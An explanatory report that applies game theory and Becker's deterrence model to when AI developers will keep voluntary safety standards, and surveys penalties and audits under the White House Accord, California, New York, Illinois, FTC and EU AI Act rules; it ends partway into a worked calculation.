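# When voluntary AI safety standards are credible: penalties, audits and the incentive to comply

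## What a voluntary AI safety standard is, and what makes a promise to follow it credible

A voluntary AI safety standard is a set of safety practices that a company developing AI models may adopt or decline. The company itself, an industry body or a government may write it. The best-known standards concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A developer that adopts one typically agrees to test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. It often also accepts capability thresholds, which require it to put certain safeguards in place before going further if tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Some standards also provide for evaluation by people outside the company.

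The main kinds of voluntary standard differ in who writes them and what backs them. Pledges to governments include the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Companies' own safety frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Technical standards turn broad requirements, such as human oversight, into specifications that an engineer can check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards for the EU's AI Act. Codes attached to a law, such as the code of practice for general-purpose models under the same Act, give a company a way to show that it meets a legal duty, but the company need not sign.

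Governments also run voluntary tests. The UK's AI Security Institute examines frontier models before release, but only when developers let it. It cannot compel access to a model or block a release it considers unsafe (Rost, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release; earlier drafts had set 90 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). In September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework supporting that order (letter published by ARI, 2026). Unless the framework is public, outsiders cannot tell whether developers are following it.

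### Why a developer might break one

Safety work takes money and, more importantly, time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists what it involves: collecting better data, testing, researching a system's effects, limiting what the product may do, and giving up some profitable products. A delay of some months may cost a company far more than the testing itself. A rival that skips the tests can reach the market first, and may then win customers who find it hard to switch, or get first pick of scarce chips and researchers.

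Much of the harm from releasing an unsafe model falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. A company that weighs only its own profit will therefore spend too little on preventing that harm, just as a factory spends too little on reducing its smoke. Customers cannot easily correct this because they have no good way to judge how safe a complex model is.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. Late entrants often do better than pioneers, so the advantage of being first may be smaller than developers believe. Companies also employ people who care what their products do, so treating a company as a pure profit-maximiser gives a worst case. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make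 established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures.

### Three questions about a standard

People who argue about voluntary standards often confuse three questions: whether the standard is good, whether developers promise to follow it, and whether they keep that promise.

A good standard is one that would reduce the danger appreciably if everyone followed it. Rost cites a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that companies' safety policies vary a great deal and share no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. This is a criticism of the policies' quality, and it would apply even if every company followed its own policy exactly. Joining a standard is a separate matter. A developer that declines to give the UK institute early access to a model has broken no promise, because it was free to decline. A developer can fail to keep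 a standard only after accepting it. For example, if it announces that outside evaluators will see each model before release and then releases one they have not seen, it has broken its promise.

Every developer will sign and keep a pledge that costs nothing, so perfect compliance with it is no evidence of safety. Tightening a standard usually increases how much a developer saves by breaking it, so the most valuable standards tend to be the hardest to get companies to join and keep.

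A promise is credible if its maker will find it worthwhile to keep when the time comes. Being sincere when signing does not guarantee this, because an executive who means every word may face a rival's launch months later that gives them a reason to break the promise.

### The terms and symbols

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supplies the vocabulary. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given that the others keep it, without an outside enforcer. Keeping a self-enforcing agreement is therefore an equilibrium. When an agreement lacks this property, its credibility depends on penalties, and five quantities describe the situation:

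- G, the gain from non-compliance, is what a developer saves or earns by breaking the standard, including the value of time gained on rivals.
- F, the penalty, is the loss that a developer suffers when others sanction it: a fine, a forced delay, lost market access or lost custom, all in money terms.
- a, the audit probability, is the chance that someone examines a given developer in a given period.
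- d, the detection rate, is the chance that an audit finds a breach that exists.
- q, the sanction probability, is the overall chance that a breach leads to a penalty: a times d times the chance that someone punishes a breach once an audit has found it.

Suppose inspectors examine half of all developers each year and find 40% of the breaches at those developers, and half of the breaches they find lead to a penalty. Then q, the probability that a breach is punished, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. Nine in ten breaches go unpunished, even though each step succeeds at least 40% of the time.

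According to Rost, the only check on company commitments in early 2026 was the companies' own reporting, and no outside body could impose consequences. This is one analyst's assessment, and it leaves out the business a company might lose, which is part of F. But if it is even roughly right, these commitments depended mostly on developers' own reasons for keeping them.

### Two developers, with and without a shared danger

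Suppose developers A and B have promised to follow the same standard, and each now decides privately whether to keep that promise. There is no auditor and no fine. In the table, A's payoff comes before B's, and the amounts could be profits in millions of dollars. The column without a shared danger uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), multiplied by ten.

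| What the developers do | No shared danger | With a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the standard | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 50, 80 | 35, 65 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 80, 50 | 65, 35 |
| Both break it | 60, 60 | 45, 45 |

Without a shared danger, A earns more by breaking the standard whatever B does. If B keeps the standard, A earns 70 by keeping it and 80 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A earns 50 by keeping it and 60 by breaking it. G is 10 in both cases. B has the same incentive, so both break the standard and earn 60, although each would have earned 70 if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to break the standard. Neither developer can escape it, even if both understand the situation perfectly.

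The incentives change if a breach by either developer creates a one-in-ten chance of an accident that costs each of them 150, perhaps because governments close down the whole industry for a time. This lowers each developer's expected payoff by 15 unless both comply. If B keeps the standard, A now earns 70 by keeping it and 65 by breaking it. Mutual compliance becomes an equilibrium, so the agreement is self-enforcing.

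Mutual breach is also still an equilibrium. Once B has broken the standard, the danger exists whatever A does, and A earns 45 by breaking it too but only 35 by complying. The developers have a coordination problem, in which each wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone.

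With these numbers, A must be at least two-thirds sure that B will comply before compliance pays. The confidence A needs is G divided by the expected loss from the shared danger, which is 10/15 here and would be 10/20 if the loss were 20, or 10/40 if it were 40. If the loss is below 10, compliance doesn't pay even when A is certain that B will comply, and the developers are back in the prisoner's dilemma. At a loss of 15, both developers do better if both comply, but breaking the standard is still risk-dominant, meaning that it has the higher average payoff when the rival is equally likely to comply or break the standard (55 against 52.5).

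This calculation includes only the developers' own losses, so the risk of an accident that would be terrible for the public but do little harm to the companies leaves them in the dilemma. Each developer's beliefs about the danger also matter. If A puts the expected loss at 15 and B puts it at 5, B will break the standard whatever A does, and A will break it too if it knows B will. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that a company that underrates the risk makes cooperation harder for its more cautious rivals.

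In a third case, a second breach adds enough danger to raise the second developer's expected losses by more than 10. That developer then does better to comply even if its rival has broken the standard, and mutual compliance is the only equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a much richer model, where two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, only restraint is. Whether AI developers face a dilemma or a coordination problem therefore depends on the size of a risk that nobody has measured well and that developers disagree about.

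### What a bare promise can do

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and nobody can verify it. A published safety pledge is close to cheap talk if nobody can check it and nobody would act on a breach.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such a message. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's promise to keep the standard is not self-committing, because if B believes it and complies, A still gains 10 by breaking its word. Nor is it self-signaling, because A wants B to comply whether or not A intends to. Believing the promise would not change B's behaviour anyway, since B's best reply to a compliant rival is to break the standard.

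With the shared danger, the promise is self-committing because if B believes A and complies, A does best to comply too. It is still not self-signaling, because A would prefer B to comply even if A planned to break the standard (a payoff of 65 rather than 45). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that such a promise conveys no information and should not affect what anyone does. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that the argument had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

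Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with 252 participants in Barcelona, most of them students. They played ten rounds for money with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player marked a slip of paper to show which move they intended to make, and then both chose. With these messages, both players cooperated in 86% of cases in three versions of the stag hunt, compared with 13% to 21% without messages, depending on the version. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those promises was kept. So people kept their word when the payoffs made it worth keeping, not merely because they had given it in writing.

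The size of the effect in coordination problems is less certain. Charness reports an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues on a similar game in which both players sent messages. Players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time and made it 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. Timing also seems to matter. When Charness had senders commit to a move before writing the message, results were not dramatically different from those without messages. A developer that publishes a safety policy after setting its release date is in much the same position as those senders.

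All the players in these experiments had a sheet listing the exact payoffs, and they had about ten dollars at stake. AI developers have to guess the payoffs and may not be able to tell afterwards whether a rival complied. The experiments are good evidence that a promise can move people from one equilibrium to another, but weaker evidence that it would do so among companies that disagree about how large the shared danger is.

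A developer that doubts the danger, or doubts that its rivals will comply, needs another reason to follow the standard. A penalty can give it one, because it lowers the payoff from breaking the standard whether or not rivals comply. How well the penalty deters depends on how its expected size, q times F, compares with G.

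## The compliance condition: how penalty and audit probability combine

Take one developer that has joined a standard and is deciding whether to keep it. An auditor has fixed how often it examines developers, and nothing this developer does will change that. If the developer complies, it earns its ordinary profit. If it breaks the standard, it earns that profit plus G, and with probability q it also loses F. A breach is therefore worth G minus q times F on average, and complying is at least as profitable when

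q × F ≥ G

This is the compliance condition. Since q is itself a product, the full version is

audit probability × detection rate × chance of punishment after a finding × F ≥ G

The derivation assumes that a developer keeps G even if it is caught. A regulator might instead take the gain away, for example by making the developer withdraw a model it released early. If q is 0.05, this reduces the required penalty only from 20 times G to 19 times G, not counting the lost gain, because 95% of violators are not caught and lose nothing.

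### Becker's model

Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that a punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offence. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its modern mathematical form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, supposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is the economist's measure of how much a person values an outcome. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility is

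p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Becker's p and f correspond to q and F. For someone who values every dollar equally, the expression simplifies to Y − pf, so the offence is worthwhile only if its gain exceeds the expected punishment. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the research that followed Becker, uses this simpler version.

Becker assumed that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. He also converted every punishment into an equivalent sum of money, as the definition of F does.

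He did not assume that offenders know everything or calculate perfectly. A developer acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. If the true figure is 5% and the developer believes it is 1%, the penalty has to be five times as large to have the same effect.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor examines one developer in five each year and finds half of the breaches at those developers, and a regulator punishes half of the breaches found. Then q, the probability that a breach is punished, is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. If breaking the standard is worth 20 million dollars, the penalty must be at least 400 million to deter it. If the law caps the penalty at 1 million, it deters only breaches worth 50,000 dollars or less, and avoiding even a short delay to a major product is probably worth more than that.

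The table keeps the gain at 20 million dollars and changes the three factors.

| Audit probability | Detection rate | Chance of punishment after a finding | q | Penalty needed (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 400 |

In the last row, the auditor examines every developer every year and never misses a breach, but the regulator punishes only one finding in twenty. The developer's incentive to comply is therefore the same as in the first row. Because the factors multiply, q can never be higher than the lowest of them.

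It also follows that improving the weakest part of the process lowers the necessary penalty most. Starting from the values in the first row, raising the audit probability by ten percentage points cuts the penalty to about 267 million dollars, while raising the detection rate by the same amount cuts it only to about 333 million.

The chance of punishment after a finding may be the hardest of the three to estimate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for AI errors, includes the probability that an error, once it has happened, can be proved to a court's standard. No benchmark, certified procedure or codified rule of evidence would let anyone determine that probability from an audit report. Changes in the law have made proof easier, but nobody can say by how much. A regulator trying to prove in court that a developer breached a safety standard could run into the same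 difficulty, although such a breach is different from an error by an AI system.

The size of the penalty can also affect q. Becker noted that juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, and Polinsky and Shavell add that severe sanctions may lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. If a regulator raises a fine from 100 million to 400 million dollars but becomes half as likely to impose it, the expected penalty doubles instead of quadrupling.

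### Caps on the penalty

If the law caps a penalty, the penalty can deter only breaches worth less than q times the cap. Such caps are common outside AI. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) mention that many US states limit the fine for breaking an environmental rule, for example to 5,000 dollars a day. Even over a full year, that fine would total only about 1.8 million dollars. With q at 0.05, it would deter only breaches worth less than about 91,000 dollars.

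A company can't lose more than its total assets, however large a fine the law allows. If a start-up has 30 million dollars, a fine of 400 million costs it no more than a fine of 30 million. With q at 0.05, no fine can deter it from a breach worth more than 1.5 million.

This problem is worse under the usual economic rule for setting fines, which bases them on the harm to others rather than the offender's gain. Polinsky and Shavell show that an offender will weigh that harm correctly if the fine equals the harm divided by q, the probability of paying it. If q were 0.05, a breach with an expected harm of 1 billion dollars would call for a fine of 20 billion. An offender whose assets are smaller than the fine has too little reason to comply, and most companies' assets would be smaller than the fine for a large accident.

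### Late penalties and repeated audits

A developer gains from a breach straight away but may pay for it years later, after an investigation and appeals. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer gives to next year's money relative to this year's. For a penalty that arrives after T years, the condition becomes

q × δᵀ × F ≥ G

With a three-year wait, the 400 million dollars in the worked example must rise to about 549 million if δ is 0.9, and to almost 1.2 billion if δ is 0.7. A developer might discount as heavily as 0.7 if it expects either to dominate the market or to fail before the case ends.

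Repeated audits make detection more likely, at least for some breaches. In the worked example, the chance that an auditor examines the developer and finds the breach is 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one detection over n years is 1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ, which is 41% over five years and 65% over ten. Half of findings go unpunished, so the chance of at least one penalty in five years is about 23%.

Repeated audits strengthen the incentive to comply if the breach happens once and leaves a lasting trace. If a developer skips a single test and the gap in its records remains, any of five successive audits can catch it. Deterring a one-off gain of $20 million then requires a penalty of about $88 million, before discounting. But if the developer saves another $20 million each year by continuing to skip tests, and could start complying at any time, each new audit comes with a new gain. The penalty needed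 is still $400 million for each year's breach.

The formula for repeated audits also assumes that each audit is independent of the others. This assumption fails if an auditor's methods can reveal only half of all breaches, because the auditor will miss the other half every year. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in those it checks. Its chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. They conclude that better detection within each audit matters more than how often audits take place.

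A regulator can get more compliance from the same fine by making future audits depend on past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe a result by Winston Harrington, in which a regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record and treats one more severely. A firm may then comply even though complying costs more than the expected fine for that period, because a breach would also expose it to harsher enforcement later. In effect, F includes the cost of moving into the stricter group.

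### A gain that grows with the lead

So far G has been a fixed sum, but in a race it depends on how much time the breach saves. Suppose a lead of t months over rivals is worth $5 million times t squared, because early customers attract others. Saving two months is then worth $20 million, and saving six months is worth $180 million. With q at 0.05, the penalty needed to deter the breach rises from $400 million to $3.6 billion.

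A flat penalty of 400 million would deter a developer from skipping two months of tests but not from skipping six. A developer that has decided to break the standard also has no reason to stop at a small breach, because the fine is the same for a large one. The penalty therefore has to grow with the lead the developer gains by skipping tests.

A forced delay does this if the regulator sets its length in proportion to the time saved, but it must also be long enough to make up for the breaches that go unpunished. If a month of delay harms a developer as much as a month of lead helps it, and q is 0.05, the regulator must impose 40 months of delay for every two months saved. Few regulators would do that, and a developer that knows this will discount the threat.

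### Attitudes to risk

A 5% chance of losing 400 million dollars and a 50% chance of losing 40 million both have an expected cost of 20 million. A risk-neutral developer considers only the expected cost, so it treats them alike. Becker showed that a risk-averse offender responds more to a given percentage increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in the probability, and that the reverse is true of an offender who likes risk.

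Either description could fit an AI company. Executives who would lose their jobs over a huge fine have reason to be cautious. A start-up that expects to go bankrupt unless it wins the race has little to lose from a larger fine and may act as if it liked risk.

Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) find that when participation is optional and participants receive rewards, a regulator can no longer offset a change in the probability of a sanction by adjusting its size. In some cases the two have opposite effects on compliance, violation and participation. For example, a developer that fears an undeserved penalty might stay out of a standard with a ruinous fine even if audits are rare.

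### When a small chance of punishment is enough

Dividing both sides of the condition by F gives q ≥ G/F. A low sanction probability can therefore be enough for compliance if the penalty is many times the gain.

Darapaneni and colleagues give an example from India's data-protection law. They suppose that complying costs a company 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), while failing to protect data exposes it to the law's maximum penalty of 250 crore and another 100 crore in lost reputation. The company should comply if the chance of incurring these losses is above 10/350, or about 2.9%. They assume a chance of 15%, which makes the expected loss 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying. On their reading, the fine is already large enough, and compliance depends on whether the regulator can detect violations.

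These figures are illustrative. The 15% is the chance that poor protection leads to a data breach and that the authorities then detect and punish it. The calculation also assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. If complying cost 100 crore, the fine would look less adequate, because the company would need to face a 29% chance of paying it before complying was worthwhile.

The EU's AI Act can produce a similar ratio. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the Act could cost up to 400,000 euros, while the heaviest fines reach 35 million euros or 7% of global revenue. With a 35-million-euro fine, a sanction probability of just over 1% would make compliance cheaper than the expected fine. But the paper also argues that the combination of high costs and heavy fines encourages companies to obey the letter of the law while avoiding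 as many of its requirements as they can. The compliance condition omits that option because it compares only keeping a standard with breaking it. The cost estimate also excludes the months of lead that a frontier developer might give up by complying.

### Do firms respond to certainty or to severity?

For a risk-neutral firm, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Researchers have tested this, with mixed results.

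Judges have long believed that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment. Becker cited early studies of seven serious crimes in US states, which found that both reduced offending and that the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In his model this means that offenders like risk. It could equally mean that people give little thought to a punishment they don't expect to receive. The studies concerned crimes such as burglary and car theft, so they may be weak evidence about decisions inside a company.

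The closest comparison for companies is a study of wastewater from US chemical plants, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023). Where punishment was already likely and severe, increasing either reduced pollution, and certainty had the stronger effect. Where both were low, increasing either was counterproductive. If that held for AI, a token fine backed by rare audits could be worse than no fine, though a result from one industry is weak evidence for this.

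Tax authorities have run more direct tests. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2019), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay, giving some of them information about audit probabilities and penalty rates. Messages about audits made firms pay more tax, but not as the expected-penalty model predicts. Firms seemed to react to the idea of an audit without weighing how probable it was, which psychologists call probability neglect. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an experiment with Bulgarian firms. Telling firms that an audit was likely raised 1.5 times as much extra revenue as appealing to their morals, and probability neglect played only a minor part.

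Reviews of research on corporate crime give less support to penalties alone. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a summary from the US Justice Department, covers a 2014 review that found no significant effect on companies from laws (5 studies), regulatory policies (18) or punitive sanctions (10). *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which shares several researchers with the 2014 review, pooled 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not consistently. Combinations of measures deterred consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest that regular inspections work best alongside education or cooperation with the industry.

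The studies in the 2014 review compared companies at a single point in time. Such comparisons can hide a real effect, because regulators inspect and fine the worst offenders most, so enforcement and misconduct appear together. The null results are therefore weak evidence that penalties fail. But the research gives a regulator little reason to expect a very large fine to make up for a very small chance of paying it. Most of the direct evidence also comes from factories and small taxpayers. A large AI company with its own lawyers and forecasters may calculate more carefully, and would then notice sooner that q is low.

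## The penalties and audits that now stand behind AI safety standards

In late October 2026, a frontier developer that broke its own published safety rules risked a fine of up to $1 million in California. In the EU, it risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue if the same conduct also broke the AI Act. Breaking the safety accord that six companies had signed at the White House a month earlier carried no fine. New York and Illinois have passed laws that add fines from 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

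### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company undertook to put four layers of control in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
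2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", according to the National Law Review, but it has no legal force. It contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

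Under the Accord itself, F is therefore zero in the compliance condition, and better audits can't make up for that. Even if an auditor found every breach, the developer would face no fine. The findings might embarrass the company or alarm its directors, but only if they reach someone willing to act on them.

Later developments have not changed this. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The group is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and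 Industry Leaders* (2026).

### Fines for breaking one's own rules

California has taken a different approach, part voluntary and part compulsory. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but the law sets almost no minimum for what the company must promise on any of them. If the company departs from its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

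The law covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside evaluators will test every new model for two weeks before release, and another promises to use outside evaluators "where appropriate". Both then release a model after three days of outside testing. The first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. The fine makes precise promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises instead.

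New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same hybrid form with slightly stricter wording. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording could make the vaguest promises illegal, depending on how the attorney general and the courts read it.

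A developer can also change its framework, but in California it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law seems to let a company relax a rule in its framework, act on the relaxed version and publish the change weeks later. An attorney general might argue that the company had to comply with the version on its website until it published the change.

SB 53 does not require an audit, so breaches must be discovered in other ways. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Employees who work on these risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the law bars their employer from punishing them for it. So q, the chance that a breach is detected, can be above zero even without audits. An employee who knows that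 the company skipped a test may be more likely than a visiting auditor to expose it.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The law therefore gives the White House Accord some indirect force. California could fine a signatory that wrote the Accord's outside audit into its California framework and then skipped it, or one that falsely claimed to have had the audit. A signatory that did neither would face no California penalty for ignoring the Accord.

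The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the harms the law addresses. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Victims may still be able to sue under other laws, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by late October 2026, though critics had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation.

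New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The RAISE Act originally set these at $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how an amendment cut both figures by 90% and brought them closer to California's. As in California, the attorney general brings the case, and the Act gives private parties no right to sue. The chance of punishment after a finding therefore depends heavily on the attorney general's priorities and budget.

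Unlike California, New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The civil penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid charges, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A ban on operating would be a much heavier penalty than any of these fines.

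### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

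Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits begin a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the interval to fit the Illinois duties into their compliance programmes for the other two states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the Act as requiring auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditors, AI safety auditors have few generally accepted standards. Every large developer will be audited, but the rate at which audits detect violations could be almost anything.

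California has chosen to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. AB 1405, one of two laws Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, will require anyone who sells an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws to join a public register and meet rules on independence. According to CalMatters' digest *AB 1405* (2026), auditors, rather than developers, face the sanctions for breaking these rules, which are removal from the register and referral to the attorney general or another enforcement body.

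The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate more expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The developer they assess may pay them, but the payment may not depend on the result. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to use one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, a prior audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

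The final wording of the California bill gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit, since a court might go easier on a company that had one. An earlier version offered much more by shielding developers that met the verifier's standards from liability. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the exact meaning of the final wording unclear.

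California may soon go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring both laws into operation in 2027, about a year early. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check the companies' safety frameworks. Those framework checks would supply the audit that SB 53 lacks.

### Federal law

At the federal level, compulsory audits exist only in a bill, which adds nothing to q or F until Congress passes it. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier.

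The federal law most relevant to a broken safety promise is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on deceptive practices in commerce. To prove a violation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A company that told customers an outside auditor had approved its model, when no auditor had seen it, could well be breaking this law, but a company that quietly missed a vague target might not be.

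The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and if the company disobeys it, a court can impose a civil penalty. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost the company about $19 million.

The total penalty can be far higher for many violations. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. As in Harrington's model, a first false safety claim costs little in fines but exposes the company to large ones later.

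### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's heaviest fines, of up to 7% of worldwide revenue, are for banned uses of AI such as social scoring. Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at a lower level, 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine these providers only if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, and no such fine was publicly known by late October.

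Meta declined to sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the EU AI Act as one that does, but must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code, although Article 101 requires it to take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

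The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself when it has reason to, and the code provides for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. There is no fixed audit rate. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a developer with many European customers more than the fine.

| Regime | Who must or may join | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by late October 2026 |
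|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies chose to sign | Yes, with no set schedule | None | No enforcing body |
| California SB 53 | Compulsory for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None required | $1 million per violation | No publicly known fine |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compulsory registration for auditors; audits optional for developers | Optional | Auditors lose registration and face referral | Register not yet open |
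| New York RAISE Act | Compulsory above the same revenue threshold | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory above the same revenue threshold | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Starts January 2027 |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act | Would be compulsory for the largest developers | By licensed verifiers | None in force | Not law |
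| FTC Act, section 5 | Applies to commercial claims generally | None required | Usually no fine at first; $53,088 per violation of an order (2025) | $5 billion from Facebook in 2019, over privacy |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory for providers of general-purpose models; code optional | No fixed schedule | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No publicly known fine |

### How likely a penalty would have to be

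From these amounts, we can calculate how likely a sanction must be under each law to deter a violation. Suppose a developer with revenue of $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week, could release a model one week earlier by skipping a test it had promised to run. Some developers are much larger. Google's parent Alphabet reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, and Meta reported about $201 billion. The three state laws also cover companies with revenue of little more than $500 million a year, or about $10 million a week.

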